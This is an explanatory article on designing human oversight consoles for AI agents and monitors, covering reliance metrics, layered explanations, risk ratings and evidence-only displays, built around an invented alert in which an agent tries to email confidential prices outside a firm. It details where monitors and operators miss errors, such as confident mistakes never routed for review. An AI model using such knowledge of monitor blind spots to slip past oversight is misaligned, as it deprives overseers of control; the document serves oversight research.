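# Human oversight interfaces for AI safety tools: layered displays, AI-written explanations and over-trust

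## What an oversight console shows and how trust in it is measured

An oversight console is a screen where a person, called the operator, monitors an AI system, reads risk alerts, and approves, stops or corrects the system's actions. The operator may be a security specialist, a manager or an ordinary user. Many consoles are used to supervise agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser, files or email.

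Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring a system's operation and output, and intervening when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a person who approves whatever appears on the screen is not providing effective oversight.

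Operators rarely see the raw behaviour of the system they supervise. Instead, software scores the risk, an AI model summarises what the agent has done and explains why something looked wrong, and the console displays a recommended response. This help can make operators better at telling good recommendations from bad ones, but it can also just make them agree more often. Most of the figures that a vendor or research group might report don't distinguish between these effects. Separating them requires some definitions and one short formula.

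### An invented alert

Suppose an engineering firm has set an agent to prepare a bid for a contract, and the agent tries to email a spreadsheet of supplier prices to an address outside the company. Monitoring software holds the email and shows an alert on the operator's console. The alert has a risk level, "High", at the top, followed by two sentences: "The agent is about to send confidential supplier prices to an outside address. Nothing in its instructions mentions this recipient." Below these are a recommended action, "Block", a link to the agent's trace, and Allow and Block buttons.

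The risk level comes from a monitor, which may be a fixed rule (restricted folder plus outside address), a trained classifier, or a second language model that reads the agent's steps. In each case, a person chose the threshold for "High". The word can also mean different things. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a risk indicator based only on how easily an action can be undone, with green for easily undone and red for irreversible. An email to the firm's lawyer and an email to its main competitor would both be red on that scale because neither can be reversed.

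A language model wrote the two sentences. It may be the model that runs the agent, the model that scored the risk, or another model that was given only the score and the last few steps. It matters which one, because a model that took no part in the scoring can still write a fluent reason for the score. The term "AI-written explanation" covers any text in which an AI gives the reason for a flag, a decision or an action, including the monitor's reason for the alert and the agent's reason for sending the file. These two reasons may conflict. The recommended action may also come from a model, or it may come from a table in which the firm's security staff have paired every "High" with "Block".

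The trace, which the operator opens from the link, is the record of the agent's steps. Ordinary logging software captures the tool calls and screenshots, but any reasoning in the trace is the agent's own account. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes it as a critical challenge to give traces enough detail to inform people without overwhelming them. The interface designer chose the buttons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends adding a "Modify" button, which opens the details of the action for editing, and a clear notice that the agent will pause if nobody answers.

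Suppose the outside address belongs to the firm's auditors, and the monitor had no list of approved recipients. The score, the explanation and the recommendation are then all wrong for the same reason, so their agreement gives the operator no more evidence than any one of them alone. The monitor could also make the opposite error by recognising the auditors' address and recommending "Allow", even though the spreadsheet has a second tab with staff salaries.

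### Advice, approval, watching and audit

People use the word "oversight" for several jobs besides stopping an email before it is sent. An operator may review a single piece of advice, as when a radiologist reads a scan alongside a program's estimate of the chance of a haemorrhage. With an approval prompt, like the one in the invented alert, a person allows or refuses an agent's next action before it runs. Other operators watch a running agent and can stop it, but don't approve its actions. Auditors read traces after the work has finished, often many at a time.

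Deployers have to mix these jobs because nobody can approve every step of a long chain of actions, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). It recommends that deployers choose among approval checkpoints, live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight based on each action's risk, reversibility and complexity. Gaube and colleagues instead divide the work by time scale. Real-time oversight corrects a single output before it does harm. Systemic oversight looks at aggregates over days or weeks and may lead to retraining the model. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts.

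Prior approval and audit can look identical on screen. If an agent has already taken an irreversible step when the prompt appears, the operator sees the same two buttons, but neither can stop or undo the step. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls this "notification rather than control".

Most experiments on reliance study how people review single pieces of advice. Their results probably apply fairly well to approval prompts, since both tasks require a decision about one case. They apply less well to monitoring, where the difficulty is noticing that a decision is needed. Gaube and colleagues point out that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring.

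### Relying too much and too little

Overreliance is following AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. An operator who blocks the auditors' email because the console wrongly recommends it overrelies. One who allows a real leak after the console correctly recommends "Block" underrelies. Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives this as a common definition, though researchers have not agreed on one. One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. An operator who checks carefully but still misses the error also overrelies.

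Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. This is hard to achieve. If an AI is right in nine cases out of ten, the operator can improve the result in only one of them and could make it worse in the other nine. Gaube and colleagues call this aim synergy and distinguish it from error detection, which is less demanding.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of appropriate reliance leads to contradictions. When a team beats the person alone but falls short of the AI alone, the person seems to have relied on the AI too little. Yet in several experiments of this kind, most of the lost performance came from people accepting wrong advice, which the definition counts as relying too much. Guo and colleagues instead define reliance as the probability that a person goes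 with the AI when the two disagree. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and split the shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely overall and the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

The division helps a console designer decide what an operator needs. An operator who misjudges how often the monitor is right may only need to see its accuracy figures, but one who knows those figures and still cannot tell which alerts are wrong needs something else, perhaps better evidence on the screen or a stronger reason to look at it.

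### The usual experiment

The standard design for measuring reliance on AI comes from studies of how people use one another's advice. A participant answers a question, sees the AI's advice, and may then change the answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and 20 of them used this sequence or a longer version of it. Twenty of the 22 tested lay people or crowd workers, so their results may not apply to trained operators.

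The simplest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of final answers that match the advice, but it includes people who would have given that answer anyway. The switch fraction avoids this problem by measuring how often people change their first answer after seeing the advice. Neither measure depends on whether the advice was right. Final accuracy does, and 16 of the 22 studies reported it, but accuracy alone does not show how people reached their answers.

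Schemmer and colleagues proposed a finer pair of measures in 2023, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out in full. Among cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, relative AI reliance is the share in which the person changed to the right answer. Among cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept the right answer. If a participant corrects 15 of 20 initial mistakes when the AI is right, and keeps 4 of 10 correct answers when the AI is wrong, the scores are 0.75 and 0.40. The participant has gained 15 right answers and lost 6, and reporting only the net gain of 9 would hide the losses.

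These measures fit a console badly because its operator normally sees the score and the recommendation from the start, so there is no first answer on record. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, note that many real decisions include no independent human answer, and that asking for one may anchor people to it. They therefore use the concurrent design, which presents the task and the advice together. Without a first answer, researchers cannot calculate the switch fraction or either of the two ratios, but they can still record whether the person followed the advice and whether the advice was right.

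Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that agreement and switch fraction depend on advice being either right or wrong, whereas text from language models is often partly right. An operator may press Block but disbelieve the explanation, or believe an explanation that is half true. The usual measures still work for the choice of button, but they do not capture what the operator now believes about the agent, which may affect how they handle later alerts.

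Questionnaires are easier to run, and 20 of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis also used subjective ratings. Schoeffer and colleagues treat trust as an attitude towards a whole system that develops over time, and reliance as behaviour in a particular case. Trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. For example, an operator with forty alerts waiting and ten minutes left may press the recommended button on a system she distrusts. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on an AI correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.425), and accounted for about 18% of the variation. Because this correlation is with agreement with the AI, high ratings are not evidence of good judgement.

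### Accuracy and the share of errors caught

Consider a choice between two options, such as Allow and Block, of which exactly one is right. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *f* the share of right advice that the operator follows, and *g* the share of wrong advice that the operator follows. The operator ends up right either by following right advice or by rejecting wrong advice, since rejecting a wrong option leaves only the right one. So:

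accuracy = *a*·*f* + (1 − *a*)·(1 − *g*)

Schoeffer and colleagues write the same sum as correct adherence plus correct overriding. The overall share of advice that people follow is, by itself, a poor guide to how accurate their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which an AI is right in two-thirds of cases and people follow it in two-thirds of cases. Their accuracy can be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they reject.

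Suppose that the monitor in the invented alert is right 90% of the time, and that the firm tests its console with and without the two-sentence explanation. The explanation raises *f* from 0.80 to 0.95 and *g* from 0.40 to 0.70. For every 1,000 alerts:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice, operator follows | 720 | 855 |
| Right advice, operator rejects | 180 | 45 |
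| Wrong advice, operator follows | 40 | 70 |
| Wrong advice, operator rejects | 60 | 30 |
| Agreement with the AI | 76% | 92.5% |
| Final accuracy | 78% | 88.5% |
| AI errors caught | 60% | 30% |

Accuracy rises by 10.5 points even though the operator now catches half as many of the monitor's errors. The same change does both because right advice is nine times as common as wrong advice, so one extra point on *f* adds as much accuracy as nine extra points on *g* take away. With a monitor that is right 99% of the time, the ratio is 99 to one. Final accuracy therefore becomes a worse measure of whether anyone is catching the AI's mistakes as the AI improves.

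In signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from noise, the usual index of discernment is *d′* = *z*(*f*) − *z*(*g*), where *z* converts a share into a score on the standard normal curve. The operator's index is about 1.09 without the explanation and 1.12 with it. The operator tells right advice from wrong about as well as before but has become more willing to agree. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a real experiment on used-car pricing. Accuracy was 61.8% with the plainest display and 66.9% with the fullest. People overrode 43.8% of the AI's errors with the plainest display and 35.4% with the fullest, though the evidence for this drop was weaker than the evidence for the rise in accuracy.

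With either version of the invented console, the operator scores below the 90% that the monitor would score alone. To beat it, she would have to catch more errors than the number of right recommendations she overturns. At *f* = 0.95 she overturns 45 right recommendations per 1,000, so she would need to catch more than 45 of the 100 errors. On accuracy alone, the firm should remove her, but it keeps her because some errors do far more harm than others. Suppose an AI error that gets through does *c* times as much harm as overturning a right recommendation. Counting each overturned right recommendation as one unit of harm, her mistakes per 1,000 recommendations add up to 180 + 40*c* without the explanation and 45 + 70*c* with it, so the explanation does net harm once *c* exceeds 4.5. Using one value of *c* for all errors is still crude, because a wrong "Block" makes an auditor wait an hour while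 a wrong "Allow" releases the salaries. The rates for each kind of advice are therefore worth reporting separately.

A safety reviewer should therefore report both final accuracy and the share of AI errors caught. The share caught measures what the operator is there to do, but it can also mislead on its own, since an operator who rejects every recommendation catches every error and is right only 10% of the time. It is also harder to measure. A console's log of button presses shows how often the operator agreed with the AI, but someone must also know which recommendations were wrong, and 200 ordinary alerts from this monitor would contain only about 20 errors. Ibrahim and colleagues propose controlled studies with planted errors. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends that evaluators measure detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental load and recovery, and that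 they not treat an approval button as evidence of oversight.

### Competing views of what to show

Designers and researchers disagree about which console would help operators catch a larger share of errors. Some favour progressive disclosure, which shows a short summary first and lets the operator open more detail when needed, with the wording and depth fitted to that operator's expertise. Others favour an evidence-only display, which shows sources and records but not the AI's verdict, reasoning or confidence, so the operator has to check the evidence to reach a conclusion. A third group favours cognitive forcing, which makes operators record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. A fourth view is that safety should not rest on individual approvals, because people who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*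 (2026) calls this approval fatigue.

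## The case for layered explanations fitted to the operator

An operator with forty alerts and ten minutes has 15 seconds for each, enough to read a few lines but not a long trace. If the console puts everything on one screen, she has to guess what to skip, and if it shows only a summary, she has nothing to check it against. Progressive disclosure is meant to avoid both problems by keeping the evidence and the full record one or two clicks below a short summary. The same alert can then serve a manager who reads only the summary and an engineer who goes straight to the full record.

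### From word processors to AI explanations

Xerox introduced the Star, an office computer, in April 1981. Its designers expected occasional users with no interest in computers, so they hid the settings such people would rarely change. The page-layout form, for example, left out the details of running headers until the user said the document would have them. In *The Xerox Star* (1989), several of the designers admit that hiding settings this way relies on assumptions about which ones people will seldom change.

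Carroll and Carrithers took a stricter approach with an early word processor. In *Blocking Learner Error States in a Training-Wheels System*, they disabled functions that beginners don't usually need but that often lead them into errors. In two experiments, people learned the restricted version more efficiently.

These precedents apply only partly to oversight. A Star user who never opened the margin settings still saw the margins on the page, but an operator who never opens a trace sees none of its contents. The Star's designers had a separate rule that the display should always show the state of the system.

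In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) applied the idea to explanations of an AI system's output. They built the E-meter, a web page that estimates how positive or negative a piece of writing is by adding up weights for 600 words. Its estimates were off by an average of about 16 points on a 100-point scale. One version showed only a gauge for the whole text, and the other also coloured each word according to its weight.

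In the first study, 74 online workers wrote about a recent emotional experience with each version. Beforehand, they expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate (a mean rating of 4.57, against 4.24 for the plain gauge). Afterwards they split 37 to 37 on which they would use again, and they trusted the two about equally. Thirteen people complained that the colouring distracted them, although scores on a standard workload questionnaire did not differ. Among those who preferred the plain gauge, 24% wrongly thought it took the context of their writing into account, when both versions used the same word weights. Some people thought less of the coloured version because they could see its mistakes. For example, one person had used the word "isolated" to express their most negative thought, and the E-meter marked it as unimportant.

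In the second study, Springer and Whittaker interviewed twelve students and analysed ten of the interviews. Half the students saw coloured words as they typed, and half saw them only after finishing and pressing a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" Several wanted to see only the few words that mattered most. Others objected that the E-meter treated "I" as slightly negative, although earlier research links frequent use of "I" to low mood. Four assumed the gauge simply compared the number of positive and negative words, so they thought it contradicted the colours. One of them later worked out that a strong word such as "upset" could outweigh several mild ones. Another student, after seeing the coloured words, pointed at the button again and asked about clicking it, hoping for bullet points on why the E-meter works as it does.

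That question suggested the design Springer and Whittaker propose at the end. The user first sees the rating, then a one-sentence explanation, then the most influential words, then the remaining words, and finally details of the training data and the model. They did not test this sequence or measure whether either version helped people catch wrong ratings. Their participants were also judging their own feelings, so they already knew the right answer, which an operator usually doesn't.

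The studies give some reason to show little detail at first, since extra detail put some people off and most people worked from simple rules until something surprised them. However, Springer and Whittaker see hiding possible errors as one advantage of simple feedback. Hiding errors may make an emotion meter more pleasant to use, but it would be a defect in an oversight console, so the console's top layer needs a different design.

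### Three layers for the held email

For the email in the invented alert, a layered display might look like this:

| Layer | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Status and consequence | The console is holding an email, and nothing has left the company. The email would send supplier prices to an outside address, and nobody could recall it. The risk rating and the buttons appear here too. |
| Reasons and evidence | The recipient's address and any earlier correspondence with it; the agent's instructions; a preview of every tab in the spreadsheet; the rule or score behind the alert; how often alerts of this kind have been right; what the monitor could not check. |
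| Full record | Every tool call and screenshot, the agent's stated reasoning, the monitor's input and output, and the threshold for "High". |

The top layer shows what will happen and whether anyone can undo it, which the operator needs to know even if the monitor is wrong. The middle layer would expose both errors described earlier. A note that the monitor has no list of approved recipients would prompt the operator to look up the address and find that it belongs to the auditors. The preview would show the tab with staff salaries. An AI model left to write its own explanation might omit both, so the designer should make them compulsory fields.

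Microsoft similarly advises designers of AI products to help users understand how often the system may make mistakes, and to let them access an explanation of why it behaved as it did.

### Layers on request and views fixed by role

The manager responsible for the bid needs to know how much harm a leak would do, whether the email can wait until tomorrow, and who else could decide. A procurement officer, the domain specialist here, needs to see the file, the recipient and the agent's instructions. She may recognise the auditors' address at once, but only if the console shows it. The engineer needs the rule, the threshold and the raw log to find out whether the monitor will make the same mistake again.

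Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, distinguishes local explanations of a single output from global explanations of how a model works overall. The procurement officer can decide about this email mostly from a local explanation, but the engineer also needs a global one.

A console can handle these differences by giving each role a fixed view or by letting everyone open further layers on request. Fixed views are easier to teach, and they keep confidential material, such as the salaries, from people who have no right to see it. Carroll and Carrithers' results provide some support for fixed views when the operator is a beginner. But a job title is a poor guide to what a person knows about a particular alert. For example, the manager may have hired the auditors, while the engineer may never have heard of them.

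Interviews by Do, Babbar and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Industry Practitioners' Experiences in Generative AI Governance*, also suggest that job titles are a poor guide to how much explanation people need. The researchers, who work at IBM, showed ten practitioners a mock-up of a governance tool. It opened with a dashboard of scores, followed by charts and then by single transactions that highlighted where an answer departed from its sources. All ten liked it. Although they build, test or monitor AI models for their jobs, they still asked what some scores meant, such as "faithfulness", which measures how well an answer agrees with its sources. They also wanted to know which model and data a score described, and how to fix a violation. Do and colleagues did not interview regulators or end users. They also did not ask anyone to find an error with the mock-up, so they did not test whether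 the features practitioners wanted would help them.

People who can open layers on request can correct for a badly chosen starting view, but only if they know there is something worth opening. A sensible compromise is to choose the first layer by role and let everyone go deeper, except where confidentiality forbids it. The procurement officer would start in the middle layer and the manager at the top. None of the studies above compares this arrangement with either of the simpler ones.

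### Colours, words and numbers for risk

Most operators will read the risk rating before anything else, so an error there does the most damage. Colours are the quickest kind of rating to read. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) lists traffic-light colours among the reasons risk matrices became so common. But a colour usually stands for a range of scores, and two cases with the same colour can differ greatly.

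Words have the same problem, and people also disagree about what they mean. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cites research by Budescu, Broomell and Po in which people understood verbal descriptions of risk very differently, even when they had guidelines on what the terms meant. The same article reports Hubbard's finding that 75% of responses on a five-point scale are a 3 or a 4. If a console's reviewers behave the same way, its five-level scale will give little more information than a two-level one.

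A probability is more exact, but the operator has to know what it is a probability of. Ma notes that an AI model's confidence is usually the probability it assigns to its own label. A score of 0.9 on a monitor may therefore mean a 90% chance that the email belongs in the category "confidential data leaving the company", while the chance that sending it would hurt anyone could be far lower.

Many risk displays combine probability and severity in a matrix. Suppose that severity runs from 0 to 1, with 1 the worst outcome, and that both scales have a cut-off at 0.5. A risk below both cut-offs is low, a risk above one of them is medium, and a risk above both is high. Expected loss is probability times severity:

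- A risk with probability 0.45 and severity 0.45 has an expected loss of 0.2025. The matrix puts it in the low cell.
- A risk with probability 0.51 and severity 0.10 has an expected loss of 0.051. The matrix puts it in a medium cell.

An operator who works down from the top rating will deal with the second risk first, though its expected loss is only about a quarter of the first risk's. Risks within the same cell can differ even more. A risk with a probability and severity of 0.01 each also gets a low rating, but its expected loss is about 1/2,000 of the first risk's.

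*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. It also showed that matrices can lead to worse-than-random decisions when more likely hazards tend to be less severe. Suppose, for example, that the probability and severity of each risk add up to 0.75. If both are below 0.5, the rating is low and the expected loss is between 0.125 and about 0.141. If either is above 0.5, the rating is medium and the expected loss is below 0.125. Every low risk is therefore worse than every medium one, and an operator would do better to pick at random than to trust the ratings. AI agents may well produce risks of this kind, since their small mistakes are probably much more common than their disasters.

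Better labels help people read a matrix, though they don't remove these errors. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, ran two randomised experiments with 2,699 people in the UK, using invented flood risks. In the first, people who saw a standard matrix did not compare risks significantly better than people who read a short text. In the second, each step on the scales stood for a fivefold increase. People who saw the steps numbered 1, 5, 25, 125, 625 answered an average of 10.39 of 18 comparison questions correctly, against 7.61 for people who saw them numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, although both groups had been told about the fivefold steps.

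A console should therefore show probability and severity as separate figures and sort the queue by expected loss when it has usable estimates of both. Often it won't. Severity may be a guess, and the product of two guesses looks more reliable than it is. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu accept that a matrix can still help people discuss which risks are high and which are low. That is reasonable in a planning meeting, where someone can question a rating, but an operator with 15 seconds will probably just act on the rating.

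### What a commercial console displays

ServiceNow's *Risk and compliance tab in AI Control Tower* (2025) describes a console for all of a company's AI systems, models and datasets. Donut charts group them into four regulatory risk classes (Low, Medium, High and Unacceptable). A separate chart groups AI systems into just High and Low, using an aggregated risk score. The console also gives percentage scores for compliance with frameworks such as the EU AI Act, based on the controls the company has put in place.

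A heatmap then plots each risk by impact and likelihood, or by risk and the effectiveness of the company's controls, depending on the filter. Users can open any chart to see the data behind it. This working product uses progressive disclosure, but for the systemic and compliance oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe, not for decisions about a held email. The documentation also shows that labels need definitions, because "High" can be a regulatory class on one chart and an aggregated score on another, and the meaning of a heatmap square changes with the filter.

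ServiceNow's documentation establishes what the console displays. It gives no evidence that people who use the console make better decisions.

### What people asked for when they oversaw an AI grader

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked people with grading experience to design a console for themselves. Each of the four workshops had three participants, who were psychologists or computer scientists. They first had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, which is again about 15 seconds per answer.

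Most participants started by regrading every answer and comparing their mark with the AI's, but they soon found this inefficient and frustrating. On reflection, they preferred to learn where the AI was weak and concentrate on a subset, such as answers with zero or full marks, or students the AI had narrowly failed. One participant wanted to start with the marks the AI was least confident about.

Their paper prototypes reflected this. All four groups added ways to sort or group the answers, and two left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests, because the buttons drew them back into grading. Some asked for confidence scores and for highlights on the words that had earned or lost marks. Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with the SMART model, a theory of what makes work motivating and sustainable, and arrived at twelve design considerations:

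| Quality of the work | What the designer should consider |
|---|---|
| Stimulating | Variety in the skills used; a meaningful contribution |
| Mastery | Understanding of the AI; understanding of the oversight role; feedback on progress and on the effect of interventions |
| Autonomous | Choice of when to act; choice of how to monitor and intervene |
| Relational | Contact with other overseers; a connection to the people affected; the relationship with the AI |
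| Tolerable | A manageable workload; a clear division between the person's tasks and the AI's |

The considerations add an overview of the AI's performance, which the three-layer alert lacks. Participants wanted to know how the AI performed across a whole exercise before they looked at single answers, and Faas and colleagues suggest that an average certainty for each type of exercise may help more than a figure for every test. An operator could also benefit from a summary screen before the individual alerts that shows which kinds of alert the monitor tends to get wrong.

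The workshops did not measure how many grading errors participants caught, with or without the proposed features. Users' requests can also be a poor guide to what would help them. Some participants wanted a chatbot with a human name or an animated penguin to make the work more sociable, but Faas and colleagues warn that human-like designs may encourage over-reliance. Springer and Whittaker's participants also expected more from the detailed E-meter than they felt they got from using it.

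### Who decides what the top layer says

Critics of layering object that whoever writes the top layer decides what most operators never see. The Star's designers had to guess which settings people would rarely need. Similarly, a console's designer, or the AI model that writes its summaries, has to predict which facts about an alert will matter. Operators are unlikely to notice a mistake if the missing fact is two clicks away.

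ServiceNow's documentation page opens with an AI-written summary, under a notice that the content may be inaccurate or incomplete. The summary describes the heatmap as identifying risks by the effectiveness of controls. The full text below it also describes the other version of the grid, which uses impact and likelihood. Nothing in the summary would lead a reader to suspect that it leaves this version out.

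Defenders reply that the operator can always open the record. This is an advantage over a summary alone, and it lets an auditor reconstruct the case later. The record's value at the moment of decision depends on how often operators open it when the top layer is wrong. Suppose an operator opens the record for one alert in ten, equally often whether the top layer is right or wrong, and spots 80% of the top layer's errors when she does. She will catch only 8% of those errors overall. To catch 60%, she would have to open the record for three-quarters of the alerts where the top layer is wrong.

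Springer and Whittaker's interviews suggest that people look more closely when something violates their expectations, and a smooth summary gives them little reason to. Experiments on traces are needed to test whether summaries of an agent's work have this effect. Meanwhile, a designer can make the reply more credible by building the top layer from logged facts instead of free AI-written prose, and by opening the evidence automatically for irreversible actions. The console should also log which layers operators open, so that a test with planted errors can show whether they look deeper when the summary is wrong.

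## The case for showing evidence without a verdict

The layered console still opens with a risk rating and a recommended action. Supporters of an evidence-only display would remove both. For the held email, the AI would find and quote the records from the console's middle layer, and the operator would work out for herself whether the email was a leak.

### Explanations that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues that an explanation improves a decision only if it helps the person check whether the AI's answer is right. Its main example is a maze. If an AI says only that a route to the exit exists, a person has to trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding a route. NP-complete problems in computer science are similar, since finding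 a solution may take exponentially long but checking a proposed one is fast.

Two explanations can look alike on screen even though only one lets the reader verify the AI's answer. If an AI gives Ulm as Einstein's birthplace, it can highlight the sentence in a trusted source that names the town, which is enough to confirm the answer. But an AI that calls a film review positive can highlight the praise for the special effects and still be wrong, because the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible.

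Most tested explanations are of the second kind. Fok and Weld list 29 combinations of a study and a task. In five of them, people with explanations clearly did better than either the people or the AI alone. All five used explanations that people could check, and none of the other 24 did. In three of those 24, people working with the AI also beat both, but with only the AI's answers and confidence scores. The split is suggestive, though Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were known.

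On this view, an explanation can be useful even if it misdescribes how the AI reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that such explanations can give people unjustified confidence and hide a model's failures. Fok and Weld agree that accurate accounts of a model's reasoning help people learn what it can do, but consider them less important for a single decision. They matter more to an engineer repairing the monitor than to an operator judging one email.

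Checks often work in only one direction. A drawn route that crosses a wall shows the AI made a mistake, but another route may still exist. Similarly, finding a message in which the finance director asks for the prices to go to the auditors would show that the email is legitimate, but not finding one would not prove a leak.

### Why people skip the check

Checking an AI's answer takes effort, even when it is possible. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat overreliance as a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from a right answer, and they accept the AI's answer when checking doesn't seem worth it.

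In a simplified model, a console operator thinks the monitor is wrong with probability *p*, gains *B* from catching an error and spends effort *C* on each check. She checks when *pB* > *C*. If the monitor improves from 90% to 99% right, *p* falls from 0.10 to 0.01, so the most effort worth spending on a check also falls by a factor of ten.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes that had four possible exits. They simulated an AI that was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies, and ran five studies with 731 people in total:

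- In the first, some people saw only the AI's chosen exit and others also saw its route highlighted. The highlighting made no clear difference on small and medium mazes, but on the largest, a 50-by-50 grid, it reduced overreliance.
- In the second, people who got the route as written directions ("left, up, right...") overrelied more than people who saw it highlighted.
- In the third, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.
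- In the fourth, people overrelied less when a right answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.
- In the fifth, people placed a higher value on explanations that were easier to follow, and on explanations for harder mazes.

The results fit the theory well, but the researchers drew every wrong route through a wall, so the error was visible in the explanation itself. Errors in a language model's explanation of an alert may not be so easy to see. The experiments support making the AI's answers easy to check, but they don't show whether the interface should display the verdict, because participants saw the AI's answer in every version.

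### Evidence for and against each option

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues for removing the verdict. He imagines two advisers with equally good judgement. Bluster always says what to do and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are proposing and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you raise. When Miller described the two in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. This preference doesn't show which adviser improves people's decisions.

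Miller's argument rests on how people reach a judgement. According to research he cites, expert decision-makers use intuition to pick out a few likely explanations, then look for facts that support or undermine each one. A recommendation interrupts this process by fixing attention on one answer. If the person finds that answer unconvincing, the usual explanation offers little help with the others, because it was written to justify the recommendation. In Miller's alternative, which he calls "evaluative AI", the person chooses which options to examine and the AI supplies evidence for and against each.

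For the held email, such a display might look like this:

| Possible explanation | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is leaking prices | The address is outside the company, and the agent's instructions don't mention it | The firm has written to this address before |
| The agent is helping the auditors | The address matches the one on the auditors' letters | No message asks for this file |
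| The agent has the right recipient but the wrong file | A second tab lists staff salaries | The first tab contains the prices |

The third row is the most useful because neither "Block: confidential prices" nor "Allow: known auditor" would lead anyone to it, although somebody has to think of it first.

One way to fill in the table is to calculate each fact's weight of evidence. This is usually defined as the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the fact if the explanation is true divided by its probability if the explanation is false. Suppose the firm has written before to the recipients of 60% of legitimate emails but only 6% of leaks. Earlier correspondence then multiplies the odds that an email is legitimate by ten. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that applies the method to images of skin, showing evidence for and against different cancer diagnoses.

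Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Towards the New XAI*. Participants who saw evidence without a verdict made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than those given recommendations or only explanations. They also rejected good advice slightly more often than those given recommendations.

Miller recommends evaluative AI for medium- or high-stakes decisions that are rare enough for people to explore the options. It therefore suits reviewing an agent's irreversible action, but not working through a queue of forty alerts.

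### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments

Google DeepMind tested a plainer display that gave people quotations without sorting them into for and against. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people recruited online judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Trained fact-checkers supplied the correct labels.

The researchers also built an AI fact-checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects word-for-word quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs. They took the most common verdict as the AI's answer, and the share of the remaining runs that gave it as the AI's confidence. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people working without it.

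People were still useful despite those figures, because the AI was much less accurate when its runs disagreed. Jain and colleagues therefore accepted the AI's verdict whenever its confidence was above 0.62 and sent the other 280 sentences to people. On these 280, the AI scored 60.5% and a majority vote of several people scored 71.3%. The combined system was right on 89.3% of the full set, more than the AI alone.

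Routing by confidence leaves many errors unreviewed. The percentages imply that the AI made about 236 errors, of which about 111 were among the 280 low-confidence sentences. Nobody checked the other 125 or so because the AI was more confident about them. A safety console that worked this way would never show its operator the monitor's confident mistakes. The gain from routing may also be smaller on new material, because the researchers chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result.

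They then divided a new round of raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. The table gives results for the 280 low-confidence sentences. "Better" and "worse" mean a statistically significant difference from the unaided group.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
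| No AI help | 71.3% accurate | 61.5% accurate |
| Search results only | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Search results and selected quotations | Better (79.3%) | No clear difference (64.0%) |
| Quotations and reasoning, with or without confidence (two groups) | Better | No clear difference |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear difference |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
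| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Better (86%) | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | Better (84%) | Worse |
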